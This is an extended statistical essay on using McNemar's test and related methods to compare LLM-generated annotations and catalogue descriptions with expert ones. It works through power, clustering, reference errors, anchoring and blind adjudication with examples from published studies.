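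A difference measured on a small sample can also point in the wrong direction. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, tested methods for choosing which frames of a long video to show a question-answering model. On the full set of 900 questions, no method was significantly better than taking evenly spaced frames. Lin also drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions, and in 35.8% of them the effect had the opposite sign from the full set. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable difference was 8.3 to 10.4 points, depending on the comparison, while published gains on sets of a few hundred questions are typically 1 to 5 points. One method that added a transcript gained 6.5 points on 200 questions that Lin had also used for development, but only 1.7 points on all 900.

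### Close comparisons on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank LLMs by their accuracy on shared sets of questions, so comparing two models involves the same kind of paired data as comparing two sets of annotations. Kotawala checked how many published rankings are based on enough questions. He took five models and four tasks from one leaderboard, which gave ten pairs of models per task and 40 comparisons. For each, he calculated how many questions a study would need for 80% power if the true gap equaled the observed one. He called the comparison "unresolved" if the benchmark had fewer questions than that.

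Eleven of the 40 comparisons were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to two points and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. All 23 comparisons with larger gaps were resolved. The benchmarks had between about 1,200 and 10,000 questions, so even test sets much larger than those in many annotation studies could not reliably separate models that were a point or two apart. Kotawala also compared adjacent models in the top ten of a second leaderboard, using 12,032 questions, and four of the nine comparisons were unresolved.

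An unresolved comparison can still be statistically significant, however. A comparison is unresolved whenever the observed gap is less than 2.80 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value above about 0.005. In one of the four unresolved comparisons on the second leaderboard, one model alone was right on 787 questions and the other alone on 684. The p-value was 0.007, but the formula gave a required sample size of 13,086 questions, about a thousand more than the benchmark had. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair this measure contains no information beyond the p-value. It is mainly useful for planning the size of the next benchmark.

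Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in calculating sample sizes. Suppose two models answer 65% and 60% of questions correctly, and the correlation between their results is 0.30. A paired test then needs 1,028 questions. A researcher who has only a calculator for separate samples might multiply its answer by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing. Kotawala reports that a standard textbook formula and two widely used programs, G\*Power and R's pwr package, give 736 for this example. The adjustment reduces this to 515, about half the correct number.

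The starting figure of 736 is wrong because it allows for sampling error in only one of the two accuracies, though the multiplication is nearly right. Two separate samples would need about 1,470 questions each, and 70% of that is about 1,028. Researchers can check this example in their own software before relying on it. A study with half the required number of items has about 51% power instead of 80%. In the search example, the same mistake would give about 440 queries instead of 875.

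### Power calculated after the result

Researchers with a non-significant result sometimes calculate the power of their test afterwards, using the difference they observed as if it were the true one. If this "observed power" is high, they argue that the test would have found a real difference, so there probably is none. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) explain why this argument fails in *The Abuse of Power*. They found 19 journals that had published advice in favour of power calculations after an experiment.

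Observed power is only another way of expressing the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. In a test like McNemar's, a clearly non-significant result therefore always has low observed power, so high observed power can never be used to argue that such a result shows there is no difference.

Using observed power to interpret non-significant results also ranks studies in the wrong order. Suppose two studies of 200 queries each have splits of 22 to 14 and 19 to 17. Observed power is about 27% in the first and 6% in the second, so someone who trusts it would conclude that the first gives better evidence of no difference, even though its observed loss is four points and the second's is only one.

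After a non-significant result, the true difference could still be larger than the minimum detectable difference, so that figure is not an upper limit. For the 200 queries, the test had 80% power to detect a loss of 8.4 points, but the 95% interval extends to a loss of 9.9 points. The interval includes a loss of nine points, even though the test would detect a true loss of that size more than 85% of the time. This happens because the power calculation ignores the observed difference. The observed loss was four points, which makes larger losses more plausible than they would be if the observed difference had been zero.

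Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that a power analysis is not automatically invalid just because it is done after data collection. This is a fair point when the difference used in the calculation does not come from the results. For example, if a library had decided that a three-point loss would matter, it could calculate that a study with 200 queries and 18% discordance has only 17% power to detect one. That is a useful criticism of the design, before or after data collection, but it does not show which differences the data support. Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals for that purpose. They also recommend equivalence tests, which need their own sample-size calculation.

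### Queries that share a document

All these calculations assume that the queries are independent, but researchers often write several queries for each document or dataset. If the LLM leaves an important term out of one description, several searches for that document may fail and count as separate discordant pairs, even though they have a single cause.

The intra-cluster correlation measures how similar the scores of −1, 0 and +1 are within a document. It is 0 if two queries for the same document are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always have the same score. Only similarity in the *difference* between the conditions matters, so a document that is equally hard to find with either description gives scores of zero and does not cause this problem.

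For clusters of m queries each, the variance of the estimated difference is larger by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

Suppose the 200 queries come from 40 documents, with five queries each, and the intra-cluster correlation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8, so the 200 queries are equivalent to about 111 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.0 to 4.0 points, and the 95% interval widens to about −11.9 to +3.9. The power to detect a true four-point loss falls from 27% to 17%.

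Writing more queries for the same documents does not help much. With 40 documents and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 40/0.2, or 200, however many queries there are. The study needs an effective size of 875, so it needs more documents. At five queries per document, it would need 315 documents and 1,575 queries.

Researchers can also adjust the test itself. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compares patients' answers to a set of questions with answers relatives gave on their behalf. Each patient and relative answered several questions, so the answers were not independent, and the study used Durkalski and colleagues' adjusted version of McNemar's test. For each cluster k, with n_k items, the net difference is (b_k − c_k)/n_k. The test statistic is the squared sum of these differences divided by the sum of their squares.

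If all clusters are the same size and none has more than one discordant pair, the adjusted statistic equals the ordinary one, which is 64/36, or 1.78, for the 200 queries. Suppose instead that the 36 discordant pairs come from only nine documents. The LLM description loses all five queries for four documents and two queries for a fifth. It gains all five queries for two documents and two queries for each of two others. The totals are still 22 losses and 14 gains, but the statistic falls to 64/162, or 0.40, and the p-value rises from 0.18 to 0.53. In effect, the study has nine discordant documents, five favouring the expert and four favouring the LLM, instead of 36 independent discordant queries.

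When clusters are large, even a small correlation within them can greatly increase the number of questions needed. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 leaderboard questions into their 14 subjects, which averaged 859 questions each. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart, the intra-cluster correlation was only 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5, which raised the required number of questions from 433 to 13,621. Accounting for subject clusters raised the number of unresolved comparisons from four to six out of nine. Other groupings, such as by difficulty, left five to nine unresolved, while random groups left four.

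Whether this correction is appropriate depends on the claim. If the 14 subjects are a sample from a wider range of subjects, a model's advantage in a few of them may not carry over to others, and the correction is needed. If the claim concerns only those 14 subjects in the same proportions, the subjects are not a source of sampling error. Similarly, a library that tests descriptions in chemistry and physics can treat the result as evidence about those two collections, but two subjects are far too few to support a claim about the whole library.

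### Variation between runs

Rounding errors can change a word early in an LLM's answer and so alter the rest, even at temperature zero, which should in principle remove the randomness. Kübler and colleagues re-ran Llama-3.1 8B in four ways that should have made no difference. Repeating the identical command changed 1.3% of the scores from right to wrong or the reverse. Using different software, different hardware, or a single processor instead of eight changed between 2.4% and 2.8%.

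These changes largely cancelled out. Overall accuracy never moved by more than 0.14 points, although accuracy on one task with only 756 questions moved by 0.53 points. In the simple repeat, 328 of the 331 changed scores came from a set of 5,000 difficult maths problems, and none came from the 12,032 questions in the largest benchmark. The maths problems require long written answers, in which an early change can affect more of the text that follows. Written descriptions of documents may be similarly unstable, while one-word relevance labels may be less so.

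Other models vary more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often LLMs changed their verdicts when judging the same answers repeatedly. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, and between 13% and 14% for both at temperature 1.0.

McNemar's test remains valid when there are independent changes of this kind, but they lower its power by creating extra discordant pairs in both directions. The standard error already includes this effect. Averaging several runs for each query reduces this part of the error, though the benefit may be small. If two runs differ on 2.8% of queries, the choice of run contributes half of that, 0.014, to the total variance of 0.178 in the search example. Averaging a very large number of runs would therefore reduce the standard error only from 3.0 to 2.9 points. If the runs differed on 13.9% of queries, it would fall to 2.3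 points, which might justify the extra runs.

Variation that affects all the items at once, such as variation from the wording of the instructions, is more serious because the standard error from a single run does not include it. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had LLMs label tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The median kappa between runs was 0.91 when they repeated the same task with the same model, but fell to 0.76 when they changed the task design in reasonable ways. Zhuang and colleagues found that changing the prompt format moved accuracy by 2 to 10 points on one benchmark, although they used only 50 questions per format.

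A study that uses one prompt has a sample size of one for prompts, even if it has thousands of queries. Its result applies to descriptions written with that prompt. To support a broader claim about an LLM, researchers would need to try several reasonable prompts and report how much the accuracy difference varies between them. The same problem affects the expert condition if one person wrote all the descriptions.

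### No disagreements at all

When a study finds no discordant pairs, the standard test statistic is 0/0, which is undefined, and the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 1. How much this proves depends on the number of items.

If the true discordant share is d, the chance of seeing no discordant pairs in n independent items is (1 − d)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when d is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* describes this "rule of three", which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3/n for the rate of an event never observed in the sample. With no disagreements in 30 queries, the two conditions could still disagree on up to about 10% of queries in the wider population. With none in 300, the limit is about 1%. The accuracy difference cannot be larger than the discordant share, so the same bound limits how much worse the LLM could be.

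Reports of zero discordant pairs also deserve a second look. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks for errors in giving epinephrine (adrenaline) to children in cardiac arrest. An LLM extracts facts such as weight and dose from the patient's chart, and fixed rules then decide whether there was an error. The researchers used 300 charts that doctors had reviewed to compare this system with a version in which the LLM makes the decisions itself. They report no discordant pairs for overdoses or delays and describe the outcomes as identical.

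Their accuracy figures contradict this. For overdoses, the system was right on 85% of charts and the other version on 72%. If both figures come from the same 300 charts, the system was right on about 39 more charts, so there must have been at least that many discordant pairs. The accuracies for delays, 94% and 92%, also require some disagreement. A third version, in which the LLM worked from a single prompt, has a similar problem. Its published counts of 34 and 0 for delays imply a gap of 11 percentage points, but the accuracies were 94% and 93%. Readers can run this check on any study that publishes its counts, because (b − c)/n must equal the difference in accuracy.

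### Tiny differences in large samples

In very large samples, by contrast, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Suppose a company runs 10,000 queries, and only the expert description succeeds on 40 of them while only the LLM description succeeds on 10. The test statistic is 30²/50, or 18, and the p-value is about 0.00002. The accuracy difference is −0.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.44 to −0.16. The company can be confident that the LLM descriptions are slightly worse, but it would lose only two to four successful searches per thousand by using them.

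Differences of this size can reach significance. When Kübler and colleagues repeated their lower-precision memory test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy over 20,282 questions fell by 0.29 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025.

Whether such a loss matters depends on what the search is for, which a significance test does not take into account. A shop might accept three more failed searches in a thousand for much cheaper descriptions, while a team searching for every trial of a drug might not. If they went by p-values alone, the company with 10,000 queries would reject its LLM descriptions over a loss of 0.3 points, while the library with 200 queries would accept its LLM descriptions despite a loss of four points.

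## Studies that score LLM annotations against an expert reference

Many studies score an LLM by how often its annotations match an expert's. This treats the expert as always correct, so c, the number of items only the LLM gets right, is always zero. If an LLM matches the expert on 190 of 200 items, b is 10 and the exact p-value is 0.002.

The p-value then depends only on the number of disagreements, not the number of items. An LLM that disagrees with the expert on 5 of 20 items would be 75% accurate and "not significantly different" from the expert (p = 0.06), while one that disagrees on 6 of 10,000 items would be 99.94% accurate and significantly worse. To test whether the LLM and the expert are equally accurate, researchers need a reference that comes from neither, such as the judgments of other experts who do not know which annotation is the LLM's.

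Some studies use expert labels as the reference and run McNemar's test only between LLMs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six LLMs on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. The best accuracy for a single model ranged from 47.5%, for classifying paragraphs of legal decisions, to 87%, for identifying contract clauses. The researchers used McNemar's test to compare "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the best of the other models, and 2 of the 20 p-values were below 0.05. They conclude that LLMs fall short of human experts, but the experts scored 100% because their own labels were the reference. A score of 47.5% would look much better if a second lawyer matched only 60% of those labels than if that lawyer matched 95%.

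### GPT-4o and the curators of Gemma

Rogic and colleagues ran a much larger study with a partly independent reference. Curators at the Gemma genomics database label gene-expression experiments with standard terms for mouse strains and cell lines so that researchers can find the experiments. Rogic's team gave the same task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each experiment, the model received the public record and, where available, the title, abstract and methods section of the published paper.

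For mouse strains, the prompt listed all 156 possible terms. The cell-line vocabulary has 46,032 terms, too many for one prompt, so GPT-4o first named the cell lines in its own words. A search program then found the 50 most similar terms for each name, and GPT-4o chose among them. This extra step caused some errors. In one experiment, GPT-4o correctly identified "BJ cells", but the right term ranked 87th in the search, so GPT-4o was not offered it.

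| | Mouse strains | Cell lines |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 6,013 | 3,377 |
| GPT-4o right | 4,636 (77%) | 1,990 (59%) |
| Curator errors found | 230 | 17 |

GPT-4o's strain terms exactly matched Gemma's in 4,214 experiments. Curators reviewed the other 1,799 and accepted GPT-4o's answer in 422. They also found 230 experiments in which Gemma's terms were wrong, often because the public record and the paper gave slightly different names for the strain. For example, one record listed "FVB", while the paper gave the more precise "FVB/N".

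Because the reviewers could judge Gemma's annotations wrong, c could now be above zero. The study reports no significance test between GPT-4o and the curators, but its counts allow a rough comparison. With the corrected terms as the reference, the curators were right on 5,783 strain experiments and GPT-4o on 4,636, so b exceeds c by 1,147. Since c cannot be larger than 230, the p-value is far below 0.001 whatever the exact values of b and c. GPT-4o's accuracy was 19 percentage points lower than the curators' for strains and 41 points lower for cell lines.

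A single curator, also an author of the paper, reviewed the mismatches, and the paper does not describe any blinding. It lists only 1,063 cell-line experiments as manually reviewed, although 1,387 still counted as wrong at the end, so at least 324 of GPT-4o's apparent errors seem to have gone unchecked.

Reviewing only the mismatches also misses errors that the curators and GPT-4o shared. If both copied the same mistake from a record, their terms matched and the experiment counted as correct. This probably happened in some cases, since many of GPT-4o's known errors came from typing mistakes in the records and resembled the curators' errors. Both accuracy figures are therefore probably somewhat too high.

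Shared errors do not affect McNemar's test. Two identical annotations are either both right or both wrong, so the item is never a discordant pair. Researchers who only want the discordant counts, b and c, can save money by adjudicating only the disagreements. To estimate each annotator's accuracy, they also need to check a sample of the agreements. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* describes a similar check on CIViC, a curated database about cancer mutations. An LLM flagged claims that might be wrong, and reviewers examined random samples of the flagged and unflagged claims.

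Rogic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often Gemma's curators agree with one another, so it is unclear how far GPT-4o's 77% falls short of what a second curator would score.

### The McNemar tests in the Gemma study

The study's McNemar tests compare automatic methods with each other on random samples of 500 experiments. GPT-4o did not differ significantly from two newer Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. These tests do not measure whether GPT-4o matches the curators, and the counts above show that it does not.

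It is also weak evidence that the models match each other. On the strain task, pairs of leading models gave identical predictions for 80% to 90% of experiments. If exactly one of the two models is right in 10% of experiments, a test with 500 experiments has less than a 30% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points in accuracy.

The comparison may also favour GPT-4o. Curators had corrected Gemma's terms where GPT-4o disagreed with them, but they did not do this systematically for the other models. A curator who reviewed 156 new cell-line predictions from the additional models found that 71 were correct. Some of these models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in Gemma.

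The researchers also ran GPT-4o on 291 strain experiments with and without the text of the published paper. Accuracy was 72.2% without the paper and 75.9% with it, a difference they report as not significant (p = 0.054). Adding the paper caused errors in 8 experiments, apparently because it mentioned other strains, so it must have corrected errors in 19 to produce the overall gain. The researchers used the continuity-corrected version of the significance test, which gives 0.054 for a split of 19 to 8. The mid-p version gives 0.036. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.3 to 7.3 percentage points, so the data give some support to including the paper and do not show that it makes no difference.

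The researchers also ran Opus 4.7 a second time and report that its accuracy can change by about 5% between runs. They conclude that differences of a few points between models are unlikely to be meaningful. But the second run covered only 20 experiments, so a 5% change is a net change of one experiment. If 5% of the results flipped at random over 500 experiments, the flips would mostly cancel out, and accuracy would typically change by only about one point.

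Changing the instructions had a clearer effect. The models often chose a specific sub-strain, such as C57BL/6J, when the record supported only the parent strain, C57BL/6. Adding one sentence that told them to prefer the more general term significantly reduced these errors (p = 0.0025 for GPT-4o and p = 0.006 for Sonnet).

### Errors in the reference

Even a heavily checked reference can contain errors. In *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* (Turner, Appaji and colleagues, 2025), students and GPT-4o labeled brain-imaging papers so that other researchers could find the data. For one task, on scanner settings, some of the human annotations went through five rounds of work and review, yet comparing them with GPT-4o's output revealed two more human errors.

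In a simpler task, the students and GPT-4o labelled the types of scan in 25 papers, with three possible labels per paper. Senior researchers had corrected the reference repeatedly, so it could show errors by the students as well as the model. Each side made two errors in 75 labels, on different items, so b and c are both 2 and the p-value is 1. The 95% interval for the accuracy difference is still about −5 to +5 points, even if the three labels for each paper are independent. GPT-4o also had an advantage because the researchers improved its prompt on the same 25 papers. Its first attempt had 12 errors, and it did better when they asked it to summarise each paper before labelling it.

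Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, estimated how common labelling errors are in four datasets that record whether a generated text is consistent with its source. They combined the answers of four LLMs, including GPT-4, on 160 items from each dataset. The combined answer differed from the original label on 18% to 39% of the items. Two experts, both authors of the paper, then relabelled the disputed items without seeing either answer. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset.

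After these corrections, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth place out of nine. Part of this shift comes from the study's design. The experts reviewed only items on which the LLMs disagreed with the original label, and there were only two possible labels, so every correction raised the LLMs' combined score. Where the LLMs agreed with a wrong original label, the error stayed in the reference and their answer was still scored as correct.

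The effect of reference errors on b and c depends on the source of the errors. Suppose an expert and an LLM label 200 documents as relevant or not relevant and disagree on 40. The expert is in fact right on 30 of these and the LLM on 10. Because there are only two labels, exactly one annotator is right on each disputed document, so a reference error on one of these documents moves it from b to c or from c to b.

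| Reference used for the 40 disputed documents | b | c | p-value (standard version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 30 | 10 | 0.002 |
| Random errors on 20% of documents | 26 | 14 | 0.06 |
| Repeats half of the expert's mistakes | 35 | 5 | below 0.001 |
| Follows the LLM in a third of the cases where the expert is right | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| The expert's own labels | 40 | 0 | below 0.001 |

Random errors in the reference make the two annotators look more alike, so they can make an LLM appear to match an expert. If the reference is wrong on a share e of the disputed documents, the expected gap between b and c is multiplied by 1 − 2e. An error rate of 20% reduces a true loss of ten points to six, and here it also makes the result non-significant.

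The error rate among disputed items may be high because these items tend to be difficult. Nahum and colleagues' two experts initially agreed on only 76% of the items they relabelled, which rose to 93% after discussion. If the experts were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each was initially wrong on about 14% of those items. Using only one expert's initial labels to adjudicate would shrink the gap between b and c by about 28%.

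Errors that come from the expert have the opposite effect and make the LLM look worse. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* describes a reference made from two people's labels for 17 features in 100 clinical notes. They agreed on 1,535 of the 1,700 labels, which went straight into the reference. One of them, a senior neurologist, settled the other 165, keeping their own original label in 93 cases and choosing the colleague's in 72. The neurologist's original label could therefore count as wrong on only those 72 items. In a McNemar's test of an LLM against the neurologist, c could not exceed 72, even if the LLM had correctly labeled many items that both annotators got wrong.

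### Annotators who have seen the LLM's answers

A reference can also be biased towards the LLM, particularly if the people who made it saw the LLM's suggestions first. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is given.

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied four policy experts who assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. The average kappa between expert and LLM was 0.44 when the experts worked alone and 0.72 when they saw the suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions.

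GPT-4's labels were the same in both conditions, but their apparent accuracy depended on which expert labels they were compared with. Precision, the share of GPT-4's labels that the experts also used, rose from 44% to 71%. Recall, the share of the experts' labels that GPT-4 also used, rose from 58% to 80%.

The study had only four experts and four transcripts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Every expert agreed with the LLM more often when given suggestions, but the increase ranged from about 3 points for one expert to 55 for another. Different experts labelled each transcript with and without suggestions, and the transcripts varied in difficulty, which may explain some of the variation.

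Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger, preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled themes in community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked alone and others saw suggestions from an LLM.

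The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. People adopted most of the suggestions even when told that they came from an AI. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. People applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions.

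This experiment had no third reference, so it does not show that the suggestions made the labels worse. The task was subjective, and crowd workers often disagreed even without suggestions, so some suggestions may have improved the labels. Experts might also resist bad suggestions more often than crowd workers. But the rise in F1 is not evidence that the LLMs were accurate, because their answers had influenced the reference.

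If assisted annotators supply the reference, anchoring can affect McNemar's test by moving items from b to c, as in the fourth row of the table. A real loss of ten points disappears if the reference follows the LLM in a third of the cases where the expert is right.

A different problem arises if the assisted annotators serve as the experts in the comparison. In the 200-document example, suppose the expert sees the LLM's labels and switches to them in four out of five disagreements, regardless of which label was correct. The counts fall from 30 and 10 to 6 and 2, and the difference is no longer significant. It shrinks because the expert has become less accurate by copying the LLM, whose own accuracy is unchanged.

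This could become a problem for databases that adopt LLMs. Rogic and colleagues recommend that curators check annotations proposed by an LLM, which could well make curation faster and better. But if Gemma does this, researchers who later want to test whether an LLM matches curators will need new annotations that curators make without an LLM's help.

### Blind adjudication

Adjudicators are also open to anchoring. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two authors re-examined disputed labels in tests of whether LLMs can detect made-up content. They worked separately at first, but they saw the original label and two LLMs' reasons for their answers. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote of the two adjudicators, the two LLMs and the original label decided the answer. With two possible labels, the adjudicators' votes cancel out, so any label both LLMs chose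 would win.

*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* reports a more balanced procedure, but it was not blind. Human reviewers and GPT-5-mini disagreed about the direction of 85 of 1,007 ratings of study quality. A subject expert read both justifications and sided with the humans on 40, with the LLM on 26, and chose a rating in between on 19. Leaving out the 19 gives a p-value of 0.09. Assigning them to the side they were closer to gives a split of 47 to 38 in favor of the humans and a p-value of 0.33. A fluent justification from the LLM or trust in the human reviewers could have swayed the expert, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts.

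Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) used blinded adjudicators in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, a study conducted within six systematic reviews of medical studies. It compared data extraction by versions of Anthropic's Claude, with a person checking the output, to extraction by people alone. Across 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies, the assisted process was right on 91.0% and the human-only process on 89.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%.

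The two error rates add up to 20%, so at most 20% of the items can be discordant pairs. If the items were independent, McNemar's test would therefore give a p-value below 0.0001 in favour of the assisted process. But each study contributed about 148 items on average, and errors within a study may be correlated. Even an intra-cluster correlation of 0.05 could raise the p-value to about 0.13 if 20% of the items were discordant. The published confidence interval for the assisted process, 90.4% to 91.6%, matches a calculation that assumes independent items, so it may be too narrow.

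This is good evidence that a person checking an LLM's work can do about as well as people working without an LLM, at least in data extraction. It does not show how accurate Claude would have been alone, so it cannot support replacing the person.

Blind adjudication can also show a clear difference between two annotators. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 with JEV, a much cheaper model that gives only a verdict and its probabilities. Blinded human reviewers checked every reference label that either model disputed in a set of 990 items. Of the disputed items, 69 came from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about which of two answers is correct. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 of these and with JEV on only one. The study compared two LLMs, but researchers could use the same procedure to compare an LLM with an expert.

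Adjudicating index terms or relevance labels need not take much work, because only the disagreements need review. If an expert and an LLM disagree on 18% of 200 documents, the adjudicators review 36. They should see the two annotations in random order, without names or justifications. The source of a written description is harder to hide because the LLM's style may reveal it. Researchers can ask the adjudicators to guess which description came from the LLM. If they are right much more than half the time, the review was not really blind.

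## Experiments that swap human descriptions for LLM descriptions in a search index

Researchers can use a search engine to test descriptions without anyone judging the text, so it does not matter whether a reader could recognise the LLM's style. The test also measures how well the descriptions support retrieval, which is one of the main purposes of catalogue descriptions.

### How the design works

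Suppose a data portal wants to compare its publishers' descriptions with LLM ones.

1. Build two indexes of the same datasets, one with each set of descriptions. Keep the titles, keywords and search software the same.
2. Write queries that each have one target dataset, without looking at either description.
3. Run every query on both indexes and record the target's position.
4. Score a hit if the target is among the first k results.
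5. Cross-tabulate the hits and misses, and run McNemar's test on b and c.

Researchers should choose k in advance, since testing at several values gives them several chances of a significant result.

The target dataset is the reference, so neither the publisher's description nor the LLM's is correct by definition. This reference is imperfect because a search counts as a miss if it instead returns another dataset that answers the query just as well.

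These experiments replace all the descriptions at once, so a query can fail because a competing dataset has become easier to match. The result therefore applies to a complete swap. A portal that adds LLM descriptions gradually will have both kinds in one index, and its search software may rank one kind higher.

### What the published studies found

No published study appears to have run McNemar's test on search hits from expert-written and LLM-written descriptions. The nearest is *Accelerating experimental spintronics research through context provisioning for LLM agents* (2026), although it used no LLM-written descriptions. It searched 63,825 scientific figures with 100 questions. The right figure was in the top ten for 92 questions when the index held the figures' captions, and for only 4 or 5 when it held numerical representations of the images. McNemar's test gave p-values below 10⁻²⁵.

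Other studies test the quality of the text instead of its effect on search. For *Web Archives Metadata Generation with GPT-4o* (2024), eight trained cataloguers graded titles and abstracts written by GPT-4o and by a human, and the researchers applied McNemar's test to the grades. In *CLARC* (2026), three PhD students scored descriptions of software functions written by an LLM and by experienced engineers. The researchers resampled the scores 10,000 times and defined the p-value as the share of resamples in which the LLM's total was at least as high as the engineers'. Because the p-values were high, they concluded that the LLM was "on par with human experts". A p-value close to 1 would support that conclusion, but one of 0.4 would mean only that neither side was clearly ahead.

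Three studies swapped human descriptions for LLM descriptions in a search index. *Keywords are not always the key* (Gan, Das and colleagues, 2025) used the London Datastore, the city's open-data portal. *Making Sense of Data in the Wild* (Graziani, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) used catalysis data on Zenodo, a public repository for research. *Structure-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Under Data Scarcity, Privacy Constraints and Out-of-Domain Content* (Zafeiriou, Koulouris and Maglogiannis, 2026) used pictures from reference atlases of forensic pathology, dentistry and geology.

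| | London | Zenodo | Atlases (forensic, dental, geology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Publishers' descriptions | Researchers' descriptions of their own data | Specialists' captions |
| LLM's source material | Title, column headers, sample rows | Data analysis, sample data, related paper | The picture |
| Number of queries | 765 | 548 | 58, 80, 80 |
| Who wrote the queries | Gemini 2.5 Flash, from dataset titles | An LLM, from summaries of the papers | GPT-5.4-pro, from topic names |
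| First result correct, human text | 73.1% | 39% | 91%, 96%, 81% |
| First result correct, LLM text | 88.7% | 38% | 29%, 11%, 21% |
| Paired significance test | None | None | None |

In London, replacing the publishers' descriptions with the LLM's raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.820 to 0.925. The difference was smaller further down the ranking, where the target dataset was in the top five for 94.4% of queries with the publishers' descriptions and 97.6% with the LLM's. The difference also shrank when the index included keywords and topics as well as descriptions. The target dataset then ranked first for 74.4% of queries with the publishers' descriptions and 83.5% with the LLM's.

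On Zenodo, the LLM descriptions were one point behind the human descriptions for the first result, but two points ahead in the top five (53% against 51%) and four in the top ten (60% against 56%). Graziani and colleagues report a 12-point lead for the LLM descriptions among the 150 questions with the least varied search results. This is weaker evidence, because the search results determined which questions were included.

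The LLM did far worse in the atlas study. Adding its descriptions to the specialists' captions did not help either, and in geology the share of queries with a correct first result fell from 81% to 76%. The atlas queries had no single target, so a human grader looked at each search's results in shuffled order, without seeing the captions or knowing which index had returned each picture.

### Working out b and c from published accuracies

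None of the three studies gives b and c. Published accuracies fix the difference between them but not their sum, so a reader cannot usually recompute McNemar's test. If the human descriptions succeed on A of n queries and the LLM descriptions succeed on B, then

c − b = B − A

The sum b + c is smallest when all the disagreements go the same way, in which case it equals the difference between A and B. It is largest when the two sets of successes overlap as little as possible, in which case it equals A + B or 2n − A − B, whichever is smaller.

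For the Zenodo top-ten results, 56% and 60% of 548 questions are about 307 and 329, so c − b is about 22. The sum b + c can be anything from about 22 to 460.

| Overlap between the two indexes | Both succeed | b | c | Both fail | p-value (mid-p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 307 | 0 | 22 | 219 | below 0.000001 |
| No relationship | 184 | 123 | 145 | 96 | 0.18 |
| As small as possible | 88 | 219 | 241 | 0 | about 0.3 |

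The same two accuracies are therefore compatible with either very strong evidence of a difference or almost none. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the indexes disagree on fewer than about 125 questions (23%). Because the published percentages are rounded, the difference could be anywhere from 18 to 26 questions. The 548 questions also come from only about 37 records, so the p-values in the table are probably too low.

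The one-point gap in first results is also hard to interpret, though Graziani and colleagues call the two figures comparable. If the indexes disagreed on 20% of the questions, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −5 to +3 points, even if all the questions were independent.

Sometimes the difference between two hit rates is so large that the overlap between their hits hardly matters. Testing the London difference still requires the number of queries. The paper reports 765, three for each of 255 datasets, but its hit rate of 88.7% is impossible with that total, because 678 hits would give 88.6% and 679 would give 88.8%. All the published hit rates fit 843 queries, three for each of 281 datasets.

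On that basis, the publishers' descriptions put the right dataset first for 616 queries and the LLM descriptions for 748. The LLM descriptions failed on 95 queries, so b is at most 95 and c is at most 227. Even with those counts, the p-value is below 10⁻¹². If the three queries for each dataset always gave the same result, it would still be at most about 0.00002. For the top five results, however, the highest possible p-value is 0.001 if all queries are independent and about 0.06 if the three for each dataset always give the same result.

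For the atlas results, McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.000001 in favour of the specialists' captions in each of the three fields, whatever the overlap.

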